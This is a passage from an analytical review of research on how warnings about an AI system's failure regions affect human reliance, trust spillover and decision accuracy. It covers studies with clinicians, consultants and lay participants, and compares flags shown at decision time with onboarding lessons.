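A lawyer who has heard that chatbots invent citations might stop using chatbots altogether, even for tasks they may do well, such as translating letters or shortening memos. The fifth premise of the argument is that people change how much they rely on an AI only in the cases where it tends to fail. If they also rely on it less elsewhere, an accurate warning can leave them worse off than no warning.

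Suppose the warning makes the doctor in the running example uneasy about the classifier in general, so she uses it for a random half of her patients and judges the other half herself. The classifier is right about 82% of all patients and she is right about 75%, so her accuracy is:

0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.785

She would have scored 82% by ignoring the warning. But she now accepts only half of the AI's answers inside the region, so a researcher who looked only there would think the warning had worked.

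| Response to the warning | AI overridden inside the region | AI overridden outside it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0% | 0% | 82.0% |
| Overrides the AI only inside the region | 100% | 0% | 91.0% |
| Also becomes somewhat wary elsewhere | 100% | 25% | 87.0% |
| Uses the AI on a random half of all cases | 50% | 50% | 78.5% |
| Stops using the AI | 100% | 100% | 75.0% |

If she overrides the AI throughout the region, she still gains from the warning as long as she also overrides it on less than about 56% of the other cases (0.09 ÷ 0.16). The same threshold applied to false alarms, but this doctor knows which patients are outside the region and doubts the AI about them anyway, so making the region easier to recognize wouldn't help her.

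### Trust in a system and trust in it for a kind of case

*Global trust* is a person's expectation of how well a system does overall, and *case-specific trust* is their expectation of how well it does on one kind of case. Soh, Xie and colleagues measured both in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019). Their 32 participants watched a household robot, which could pick up objects or move around a room, and a simulated self-driving car, which could park or drive in traffic. Each participant saw each machine either succeed at two tasks of one kind or fail at both. Before and after, participants rated how much they trusted the machine to do three other tasks.

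Their trust changed most for the kind of task they had watched, but it also changed for the other kind. Global trust, measured with a standard questionnaire, correlated very strongly with their trust in similar tasks (0.93 to 0.94) and much less with their trust in the other kind (0.5 to 0.6). A general question about trust therefore poorly predicts what people expect on cases unlike those they have just seen.

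Global trust can also fall for good reasons. Someone who believed that the classifier was 95% accurate on everyone, and then learns about the failure region, should now expect 82% accuracy overall. Her rating of the system should drop even if she trusts it as much as ever outside that region. A drop in rated trust after a warning therefore doesn't prove spillover, and we can't conclude from the unchanged ratings in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment that people kept their doubts local. To find out whether doubts spread, researchers have to ask about each kind of case separately or watch what people do.

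### One assistant, three tasks

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked people about each kind of case separately. In their experiment, 240 US adults worked with one simulated AI assistant on three tasks in random order: checking sentences for grammatical errors, planning one-day trips and answering questions about pictures. Each person handled ten cases of each task, for 7,200 decisions in all. The assistant was right on 30% of the grammar cases, 60% of the trips and 90% of the pictures.

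On each case, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time. They also gave an estimate before each new task, when they had not yet seen how the AI did on it.

Those first estimates depended on the task before. For every 10 points higher that people's estimate of the AI's accuracy was at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was 3.0 points higher in the main analysis and 4.3 points higher in a simpler one. Someone who finished a task thinking the AI was 90% accurate would therefore start the next about 9 to 13 points more optimistic than someone who thought it was 60% accurate.

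People who trust all machines would give high estimates every time, which could look like carryover. The main analysis partly allows for such differences between people, which may be why its figure is lower. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted people's starting beliefs, but only when the analysis left out their beliefs at the end of that task. Because the order was random, a general trust in machines can't explain this, so at least some of the carryover is real. Still, more than half of any difference in belief disappeared between tasks.

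Within each task, people changed their minds in the right direction but too slowly. To work out how fast they should have done so, Biswas and colleagues asked each participant before a task what they would believe if the AI's next answer was right, and what they would believe if it was wrong. The replies show how firmly a person holds a belief. For example, suppose someone thinks the AI is 70% accurate and would move to 73% after a right answer or 63% after a wrong one. That is how an ideal reasoner would respond if her belief rested on nine earlier observations (*n₀* = 9). After the *t*-th answer, she should change her belief by:

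(outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a first error should lower her belief by 0.70/10, or 7 points. Participants changed their beliefs by about half the ideal amount (0.47 to 0.52 of it, depending on which replies the researchers counted as coherent), so in the example the belief would fall by about 3.5 points. The ideal change was based on participants' own predictions of how they would react, so they learned more slowly than they had expected.

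Slow learning makes spillover last longer. If a warning about one task makes a person too doubtful about another, she will need to see many good answers before her doubt fades. Participants in this experiment saw the AI's answer every time, even when they chose to answer for themselves. Outside the laboratory, someone who stops using an AI for a task also stops seeing how well it does at it, so her doubts may never go away.

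People's beliefs also affected whether they used the AI. When the analysis included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, each 10 points of belief raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, and each 10 points of self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. (According to the paper's introduction, confidence made no difference once beliefs were taken into account, but the results show that it did.) The combined estimates imply that a 10-point change in belief about one task would shift the odds of using the AI at the start of the next by only 6% to 9%, though a warning that a system fails badly somewhere might change beliefs by much more than 10 points.

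These participants had to learn from the outcomes where the AI was weak. Nobody told them, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about warnings.

### Errors of one type, doubts about another

Spillover might be stronger when users see different kinds of cases mixed together, as most do. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a betting game and a simulated AI. Participants saw a question, the AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment and then learned whether they were right. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could know or look up the answers. The AI was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was higher when it was right.

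In one version, the questions were a labelled mix of mathematics and trivia. Partway through, the AI gave confident wrong answers to questions of one type only. People's bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. People distinguished between the two types, but the drop was still more than half as large on the type where nothing had gone wrong.

If the drop in reliance in the running example spread to other cases in the same proportion, 0.53/0.94 or about 56%, it would cancel the whole benefit of the warning. This is only an illustration, because the bets don't measure reliance directly. Participants bet on their own judgment of the AI's answer, so someone who was sure the answer was wrong could bet 10 cents. A low bet suggests that the participant was no longer sure whether the AI was right. That may be a reasonable response when the AI has just been confident and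 wrong, and its confidence was the only clue the participant had.

The type of case an AI gets wrong may also affect how far people generalize from the error. A person who can't add two numbers probably can't solve equations, so a mistake on an easy task is a bad sign about harder ones. One of Soh and colleagues' participants applied this reasoning to the household robot, doubting that it could follow a moving object because it had failed to get around a stationary one. But the same reasoning can mislead people about an AI whose strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. Raphaël Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss found strong evidence in laboratory experiments that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). Their participants concluded too much from failures on tasks that people find easy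 and from successes on tasks that people find hard.

Anthis and colleagues expected the same in their experiment with planted errors in diagrams, but the difficulty of the diagrams with errors made no significant difference to average bids. However, people's general expectations of how useful AI would be to them fell slightly more after errors in simple diagrams. Among people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors also bid less if the errors were in simple diagrams, but the researchers found this effect by exploring the data, so it needs a new test.

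The effect may have been weak partly because everyone saw all ten diagrams, in order of difficulty, and then a summary. People who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones, which made it harder to conclude that it couldn't do anything difficult. If this is right, a warning that an AI fails at something easy should come with examples of harder things it does well.

### From one system to others

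In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term *algorithm aversion* for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err. When their participants didn't know how well an algorithm or a human adviser performed, they had no clear preference between the two. After they saw mistakes, their willingness to rely on the algorithm fell more than their willingness to rely on the person. Showing users where an AI fails may therefore worsen their decisions, by leading them to abandon a system that still performs better than they do.

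Later work has narrowed the claim. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reviews studies in which people preferred algorithms to humans, for example when making numerical estimates. It also describes a 2021 study by Benedikt Berger's team, in which errors did not reduce people's reliance on an algorithm more than their reliance on a human if the algorithm could learn. Most of Jones and colleagues' participants followed a chatbot that had been wrong in all four conversations, which is the opposite of aversion. People can overreact to an AI's errors or hardly react at all, so a designer can't assume that a warning will have either effect.

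Longoni and colleagues studied a wider kind of spillover, from one algorithm to another. Across 13 studies, the 3,724 participants typically read about an algorithm or a person who had made serious mistakes in a government job, such as calculating benefits in Michigan. They then rated how likely another algorithm or person doing similar work elsewhere was to make mistakes. In one study, people who read about an algorithm rated the second algorithm's likelihood of error at 5.44 out of 7, while those who read about an official rated the second official's at 4.77. The difference was just as large among people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge.

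The researchers argue that people see algorithms as much the same and humans as individuals. To test this, they told some participants that states used different contractors, so their algorithms had very little in common. The average rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the rating for a person (4.45). This result also makes it less likely that people just disliked algorithms or expected them to make more mistakes, because they should then have rated the second algorithm worse even after learning that it had little in common with the one that failed.

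In another study, the difference disappeared when a person would make the final decision with the second algorithm's help. Spillover also made people who had read about an algorithm's mistakes less willing to apply for algorithmically calculated benefits that they might need.

These participants only read about the systems and gave ratings, so we don't know how they would have relied on an algorithm's advice. But the result suggests that separating the parts of a system could help keep a warning about one part from lowering trust in the others. A chatbot answers questions about pensions and recipes in the same window and the same tone, so users have good reason to see it as one thing with one level of ability. Biswas and colleagues recommend, but didn't test, giving different tasks visibly different settings and showing how reliable the AI is on each.

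### When doubts stay local

Other experiments had more encouraging results. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), university students looked at slides of terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err.

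An explanation can help by making errors less surprising. If a student knows that the aid can mistake a tree trunk for a person, she expects some false alarms over tree trunks and has no reason to think they mean the aid is broken. She also knows roughly which slides to be careful with. But an increase in trust doesn't show that students trusted the aid in the right cases. The explanation could have made them more forgiving of every error, including those they should have caught.

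The closest test of the fifth premise comes from air traffic control. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, had controllers look for aircraft at risk of coming too close to each other. Their automated tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable in "Free Flight" scenarios, where some aircraft departed from their flight plans. One group got a little training beforehand, including a warning about this difference.

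The trained controllers trusted the tool less in the Free Flight scenarios, as Masalonis had hoped. But on a questionnaire about how they used the tool's information, they reported being more likely in general to accept its judgments without question, which was usually the right thing to do. The warning lowered trust in the failure region without making people more reluctant to use the tool overall. Cabrera and colleagues suspected something similar when people given behaviour descriptions did well on cases the descriptions didn't cover.

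But overall performance didn't improve. The trained controllers caught more real conflicts but also reported more that didn't exist, which suggests that they had become more willing to report conflicts but no better at identifying them. Acceptance was also self-reported. The study is good evidence that a warning about some cases doesn't have to lower trust in all of them, but it doesn't show that limiting doubt to those cases is enough to improve decisions.

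A later study did find a benefit. Zingale and Woroch published it with Masalonis in 2017 and summarize it in *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook* (2019), a guide for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Novices rerouted flights around bad weather and congestion using a tool that recommended routes. Half of them learned in which conditions its recommendations would be more and less reliable, and they performed better than the others when the workload was high. Zingale and Woroch therefore advise developers to tell users about both kinds of condition. Including the reliable conditions may matter, because people who know where they can trust a tool have less reason to doubt it everywhere.

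### When it makes sense to generalize

Becoming more doubtful about other cases isn't always a mistake, because an error can be real evidence about them. Suppose a doctor is unsure how accurate an AI is on two kinds of case, A and B. Let *σ_A* and *σ_B* be the standard deviations of her beliefs, which are larger the less sure she is, and let *ρ* be how strongly she thinks the two accuracies are correlated. If her beliefs follow normal distributions and she learns something about A, her estimate for B should change by:

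change in B = ρ × (σ_B / σ_A) × change in A

If she has no reason to think that skill at one task goes with skill at the other, *ρ* is zero and she should keep her estimate for B. Biswas and colleagues use this as their standard of rationality, so they count all carryover between tasks as bias. That seems too strict, because their participants believed that one assistant was doing all three tasks, and good assistants are often good at several things. A participant who was equally unsure about each task and thought that *ρ* was 0.3 would rationally carry over 3 points in every 10, the amount found in the main analysis. The experiment therefore shows that people generalize between tasks, but can't establish that they do so too much.

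The formula also explains why the same news should affect people differently. A doctor who has followed up hundreds of older patients has a good idea of how well the classifier does with them, so *σ_B* is small and a failure on young patients should hardly change her estimate. A new user has much less evidence and should change their estimate more.

Soh and colleagues extended this reasoning to many tasks. In their model, success or failure on one task affects trust on another more when the two seem similar. This model and two related ones predicted people's trust on new tasks better than models that assume a single level of trust for all tasks. People's generalizations therefore partly resemble an ideal reasoner's, even if they go too far.

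The cause of an error largely determines how much it should lower trust in other cases. If the classifier fails on young patients with low blood pressure because its training data contained very few of them, the doctor has little reason to doubt its predictions for elderly patients. If it fails because the hospital's blood-pressure monitors give wrong readings, she should doubt every prediction that uses those readings. A warning that gives the cause can therefore help her judge which other predictions to doubt, as well as keep her from overreacting.

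A warning also differs from a surprising error, because it may contain no bad news about the system as a whole. Suppose the doctor already knows that the classifier is right about 82% of all patients, and until now has assumed that this holds for every kind. She then learns that it is right about only 30% of the fifth of patients who fall in the failure region. Its accuracy on everyone else must be:

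(0.82 − 0.20 × 0.30) / 0.80 = 0.95

She should now trust it 13 points *more* outside the region than she did before, because the total number of errors hasn't changed and she has learned that most of them are inside the region. (In the earlier formula, a fixed total makes *ρ* equal to −1 and *σ_B*/*σ_A* equal to ¼, so a 52-point fall inside the region means a 13-point rise outside it.) The trained controllers were more willing to accept the tool's judgments, which may have been a sensible response of this kind.

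A doctor who doesn't know the overall figure can't make this calculation, and may reasonably take the warning as a sign that the classifier is poor. Even with the figure, few people would do the arithmetic between patients. The warning could instead include both accuracy figures, 30% for young patients with low blood pressure and 95% for everyone else.

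## Expertise, self-confidence and willingness to think

Two doctors can read the same warning, with both accuracy figures, and only one may act on it. Four differences between people could explain this, and each is relevant to different premises of the argument.

| Characteristic | Meaning | Premises it is most likely to affect |
|---|---|---|
| Task expertise | Skill at the task itself, such as judging who will be readmitted | Recognizing the case (2), having a better answer (3), finding it without much effort (4) |
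| Knowledge of AI | Understanding of how AI systems work and fail, from training or use | Believing and remembering the warning (1), confining doubt to the right cases (5) |
| Self-confidence | How likely people think they are to be right without the AI | Thinking their own answer worth the effort (4), still using the AI elsewhere (5) |
| Need for cognition | A tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking | Watching for suspect cases (2), checking them (4) |

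Self-confidence affects when the doctor prefers her own answers to the AI's, but it doesn't make hers more accurate. In the running example, the AI is right in 30% of cases in its failure region and 95% of the others. If she knows both figures, she will choose correctly between her answer and the AI's in both kinds of case as long as she puts her own accuracy between 30% and 95%. Suppose the figures were 70% and 85% instead. Her true accuracy is 75%, but if she thought it was 90% she would override the AI everywhere, and if she thought it was 65% she would never override it. Misjudging one's own accuracy therefore matters most when the person and the AI are about equally accurate.

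### Experts who get wrong advice

Expertise makes a warning more valuable, but only if the expert stops following the AI where it fails. A specialist who is right about 90% of the patients in the failure region would then gain 12 points from knowing about it, compared with 9 for the doctor in the example.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. To establish the system's credibility, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

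| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise seems to have helped radiologists tell right suggestions from wrong ones here. If the experts had just been more stubborn, they should have lost some of the benefit of the right suggestions, and they didn't. However, some may have matched the right suggestions by reaching the same rating independently. Wrong advice still did the experts a lot of harm. Accepting all of the last 40 suggestions would have given 70% accuracy. At the published rates, the very experienced radiologists scored about 71% and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The groups were small, and nobody had told the radiologists where the AI erred.

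Experts may also lose some of their advantage if they see the AI's answer first. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians tended to use an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it. But physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a judgment.

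Other evidence suggests that experts reject too much advice. According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion have found it, and the effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. An expert who discounts all advice will avoid many of an AI's errors without knowing where they occur.

### Consultants and a task outside GPT-4's ability

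The consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* were good at their task and still did worse with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues circulated the paper in 2023, and a journal published it in 2026. The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and used GPT-4, then the most capable model available.

About half of the consultants worked on developing new products, which GPT-4 was good at. The other 373 worked on a business problem that the researchers chose because it was just beyond GPT-4's ability. These consultants had to combine figures with interviews from the company and its customers, then write a persuasive recommendation. The researchers randomly assigned people to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

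| Business problem | Correct answers | Average time | Rating for coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.86 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.90 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.33 |

Without AI, 84% of consultants were correct, so most would clearly have done better to rely on their own judgment than to follow GPT-4. With GPT-4, they worked faster and wrote more coherent recommendations, but those recommendations were more often wrong. Consultants who had the overview were wrong most often, although the 11-point gap between the two AI groups could be chance (p ≈ 0.07 by a simple test on the published figures).

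On the product tasks, the overview seems to have helped slightly. Average quality was 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 alone, and 5.86 with GPT-4 plus the overview. One explanation for both results is that the overview led people to rely on GPT-4 more in general, without making them better at telling when it was right. That would improve their work where the model is good and harm it where it isn't.

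In BCG's own account of the experiment, *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI*, Candelon, Krayer and colleagues (2023) blame the tool's persuasiveness, which makes it hard to notice when it doesn't suit a task. According to the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's think tank, even participants who had been warned that the tool might give wrong answers didn't challenge them. But the warning was general, and nobody told the consultants that GPT-4 was bad at this kind of problem.

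The accuracy figures come from a 2023 model, and a current one might well solve the problem. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe the frontier of AI capability as moving. A consultant who learned in 2023 exactly which problems GPT-4 got wrong would now have an outdated mental model and might override a better AI.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The consultants' training may have been too short and about the wrong thing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomized trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with physicians who had much more training. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

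Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT (GPT-4o) along with conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, their final choice and sensible next steps.

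Physicians who got error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who got some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The preprint's 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 may be too narrow, since each physician contributed six related scores. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the raw gap of 11.6 points implies a loss of about 23 points on each of those cases. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

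The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead physicians who have had 20 hours of AI training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial with 60 physicians, has the same limitation.

The 14-point difference also combines the effect of following bad advice with the effect of not getting good advice. A physician who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have lacked the good advice that the other group got on those three cases, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group without ChatGPT would have shown how much of the difference came from following bad advice.

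More importantly for the argument, the course taught physicians that models err and how to examine an answer. It didn't teach them which cases fail. The researchers chose where to put the errors, so a physician had no description to apply and had to be equally suspicious of all six cases. The trial is therefore a test of general vigilance, and its result says little about how the same physicians would have used a warning about, say, rare infections. (A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added warning signals at the moment of decision.)

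### People who overrate themselves

A person who expects to be right has little reason to take advice, and that expectation can be wrong. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, studied the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at a task overestimate how well they do it. They recruited 314 people online to answer multiple-choice logical reasoning questions, and analysed the results of the 249 who passed every attention check. Participants answered each question, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right on four of every six questions, and could then change their answer. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right.

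| Estimate of own score | Final accuracy | Switched to the AI when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 72% | 65% | 67% |
| Accurate | 61% | 58% | 41% |
| Too high | 45% | 27% | 27% |

People who overrated themselves adopted correct advice less than half as often as people who judged themselves accurately. The researchers conclude that overrating oneself leads to under-reliance, and He (2025) repeats this conclusion in the doctoral dissertation *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*.

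The conclusion is plausible, but how the researchers grouped people weakens it. They sorted people by the difference between their estimated and actual scores on the same six questions they used to measure reliance. Suppose everyone estimated their score at four out of six. Anyone who scored two or three would count as overrating themselves, and anyone who scored five or six as underrating themselves. Because the AI was usually right, people who ignored it would tend to score badly and be classed as overrating themselves, even if self-confidence had no effect on reliance.

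The last column of the table gives another reason for doubt. Overconfident people should stick to their own answers, but this group kept only 27% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them. That figure rests on very few decisions per person, because only two of the six questions in each set came with wrong advice. Still, the group looks more like people who had done badly for various reasons than people who were overconfident.

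Half of the participants then did a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained why their wrong answers were wrong. The AI's advice was wrong on two of the four questions, so the tutorial also showed that the AI could be wrong. Everyone then answered six more questions.

Among people whose first estimates had been off, the average error in self-assessment fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 who had overrated themselves improved from 46% accuracy to 51%, and the share of right advice they adopted rose from 24% to 36%. Neither gain met the study's corrected threshold for significance. The accuracy of the 37 who had underrated themselves fell from 73% to 55%. He and colleagues suggest that learning how well they had done gave this second group an illusion of superiority over the AI.

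A simpler explanation is regression to the mean. People selected for unusually high or low scores tend to score closer to the average next time, with or without a tutorial. Since the researchers assigned the tutorial at random, it is fairer to compare everyone who had it with everyone who didn't. In that comparison, the tutorial made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance on the second set of questions. The study therefore can't establish that correcting people's self-assessment changes how they use an AI.

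Feeling expert and being expert can also affect reliance differently. In an earlier study by Schaffer and colleagues, described by He and colleagues, people who considered themselves very familiar with a task reported more trust in an intelligent assistant but relied on it less. Asking them whether they trusted the assistant would therefore have misled a designer about how much they would rely on it.

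### Experience with AI

People who have used AI before may have learned something about its errors. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict from university records whether students would graduate or drop out. The analysis covers 283 participants. For each of 15 students, they made a prediction, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. Some participants saw suggestions from a simulated AI, and others from a deliberately weakened statistical model. Both were correct for 11 of the 15 students.

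When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer this often:

| Experience with AI | AI right | AI wrong | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some | 47.1% | 32.3% | 14.8 |
| None | 51.0% | 40.2% | 10.8 |

Experienced users were misled less, but they also ignored more good advice, mostly because they accepted less advice overall. They were 4 points better at telling good advice from bad, but the researchers didn't test whether that gap could be due to chance. In their statistical model, experience had no significant overall effect on switching.

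The experienced users rejected wrong advice 7.9 percentage points more often, but they also rejected right advice 3.9 points more often. This caution improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right in fewer than about two thirds of the cases where it disagrees with the user. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements, so the benefit there would have been tiny.

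Experience made a bigger difference when the AI explained its suggestion in a paragraph of text. Among people with no experience, these explanations were almost equally persuasive whether the AI was right (76.7% switched) or wrong (73.3%). For experienced users, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%. This is the best sign in the study that experience helps people tell good advice from bad. But Spillner and colleagues found this pattern by exploring data from a study designed to answer other questions, so it needs to be tested in a new study. They leave open whether experienced users interpret explanations better or are just more sceptical.

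Formal knowledge of AI doesn't reliably keep people from following its mistakes. In Suresh and colleagues' experiment, people who knew a lot about machine learning still accepted wrong recommendations. Stringham and colleagues' lessons helped people without graduate training in computer science more than those with it.

### Who bothers to think

Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys thinking, which is different from being good at it. Psychologists measure it by asking people how far they agree with statements about thinking. Jones and colleagues used three, including "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", where agreement indicates a low need. Wolczynski and colleagues also used three statements in their study of financial advice, and people's answers to them were highly consistent (α = 0.88).

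In the cost-benefit account, someone who enjoys thinking should find checking less of a burden. In the earlier example, checking a case in the failure region saved 1.2 units on average, and checking any other case saved 0.06. Someone who minds a check as much as losing 2 units will skip it everywhere, with or without a warning. Someone who minds it as much as losing 0.5 units will check only if she knows she is in the region. Someone who barely minds checking will check every answer and hardly need the warning. A high need for cognition could therefore reduce over-reliance without helping anyone act on what they know about an AI's errors. To show that it does help, an experiment would have to vary the warning and find that the warning changes behaviour more among people who score high.

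A thoughtful disposition doesn't guarantee good judgment of AI output, either. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether AI-written plans and drafts contained errors. Those who scored higher on open-minded thinking, a related trait, were less accurate (odds ratio 0.72, p < 0.001). They may have been more willing to accept doubtful answers, but they could also have seen errors in sound ones.

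How carefully people consider an AI's advice may depend as much on whether it agrees with them as on their own traits. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction inside one of the AI's explanations to test whether people were reading, and 87% of those who saw that explanation missed it. Everyone who missed it had already given the answer that the AI then suggested. Across the study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. Experience with AI and knowledge of the subject did not significantly affect how long they took.

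Warnings about cases where people and AI make the same mistakes can fail even with people who enjoy thinking. A doctor who has reached the same wrong conclusion as the classifier sees no reason to check it again. Steps that force people to think before they accept an answer could give her one, although they may work best for people who already have a high need for cognition.

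## Flags at the moment of decision compared with teaching beforehand

A case-level flag, such as a red mark beside a classifier's prediction, appears when a doctor has to decide about the patient in front of her. It would give her a reason to look again even if she agrees with the prediction. Onboarding instead teaches her where the classifier errs before she starts work.

A flag mainly helps with memory and recognition. The doctor doesn't have to remember the failure region, notice that a patient is in it or watch every case for signs of trouble, so her only extra work is checking the flagged cases. Because the flags mark which cases to doubt, they should also help her keep using the AI on the rest.

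A lesson depends on the doctor's memory and attention, but it can cover cases that software can't detect. Suppose an AI does badly with patients who skip their pills. If the records don't show who skips them, software that relies on those records can't flag these patients, but a doctor who has learned about the problem can ask patients whether they take their pills. A lesson can also explain why the AI errs, which helps her judge cases the lesson didn't cover.

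Neither a flag nor a lesson gives the user a better answer, so neither helps much if she is as weak as the AI on the cases where it tends to err.

Flags also differ in what they mark. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between cues about a kind of content, such as medical guidance, and cues in the AI's output, such as an inconsistency. A flag can likewise mean "the AI often fails on patients like this" or "this particular prediction looks wrong". In the running example, let *d* be the share of the AI's wrong answers that carry a flag and *a* the share of its right answers that do. If the doctor judges the flagged cases herself, is right about 75% of them and accepts the AI's answer on the rest, her accuracy is:

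accuracy = 0.82 + 0.135*d* − 0.205*a*

Flagging every case in the failure region marks 14 of the AI's 18 wrong answers and 6 of its 82 right ones. If she follows these flags, her accuracy is 91%, the same as if she applied the lesson perfectly. Flagging only the wrong answers, and all of them, would raise it to 95.5%. Flagging a random half of all cases would lower it to 78.5%, so following flags this poor would make her less accurate than having no flags.

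### Traffic lights for physicians

The best evidence that flags can help comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomized trial that Qazi and colleagues reported in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians worked through six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in the advice for three of the cases. All the physicians had training in LLMs, and the trial's registry entry, *Behavioral nudges to reduce doctors' overreliance on AI diagnostic suggestions*, sets the minimum at ten hours.

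The control group saw only the advice. The researchers also showed the other group ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give physicians realistic expectations. With each case, this group saw a rating of the advice's accuracy, as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three LLMs of different families. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in then scored the diagnostic reasoning.

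Physicians who saw the benchmark figure and the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016), so the true benefit could be very small or very large. In the earlier trial by Qazi's team, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. The two trials used different models and different physicians, so their results can't be combined to conclude that flags recover half of that loss.

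The trial's abstract gives a single difference of 7.6 points for all six cases, without separating sound advice from flawed advice. Several patterns could produce that difference. If the flags changed nothing on the three sound cases, physicians gained about 15 points on each flawed one. If the flags also made physicians doubt good advice and lowered their scores by 5 points on each sound case, the gain on each flawed one was about 20. Or physicians may have gained about 8 points on every case because the ratings made them work more carefully, which would be weak evidence that they could tell good advice from bad.

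The design also can't show which component worked, because every physician in the treatment group got both the benchmark figure and the case ratings. The figure might have lowered their expectations and made them check everything, or it might have reassured them, so that the ratings had to overcome its effect. Separating the two would take four groups, with one seeing only the figure and another only the ratings.

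A case rating also differs from knowledge of a failure region because it assesses one piece of advice, and can vary between two patients with the same disease. In effect, the physicians got a second opinion from three other models, but they didn't learn which kinds of case ChatGPT gets wrong. A physician who moved to a hospital without the traffic lights would therefore have learned little she could use there.

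Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models to spot. Models often make the same mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found with Sonnet and Gemini, so three models may give a green light to an error that ChatGPT itself produces. Such ratings could therefore work less well in a hospital than in the trial.

### The same information before or during the task

To test timing alone, researchers would randomly assign people to get the same information about an AI's errors either beforehand or as each case came up. Very few experiments come close to this design, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest are still the 2023 experiments by Mozannar and colleagues, in which the lessons and the on-screen recommendations used the same descriptions and instructions.

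On traffic lights, people who had only the lessons were 1.2 points more accurate than people who had only the recommendations (95% confidence interval about −3 to +6). On exam questions, the difference was 4.6 points (just below zero to about +9). Lessons did at least as well as recommendations, and adding recommendations to lessons didn't help. But the lessons also included practice, feedback and extra examples, so their advantage, if it is real, may be unrelated to timing.

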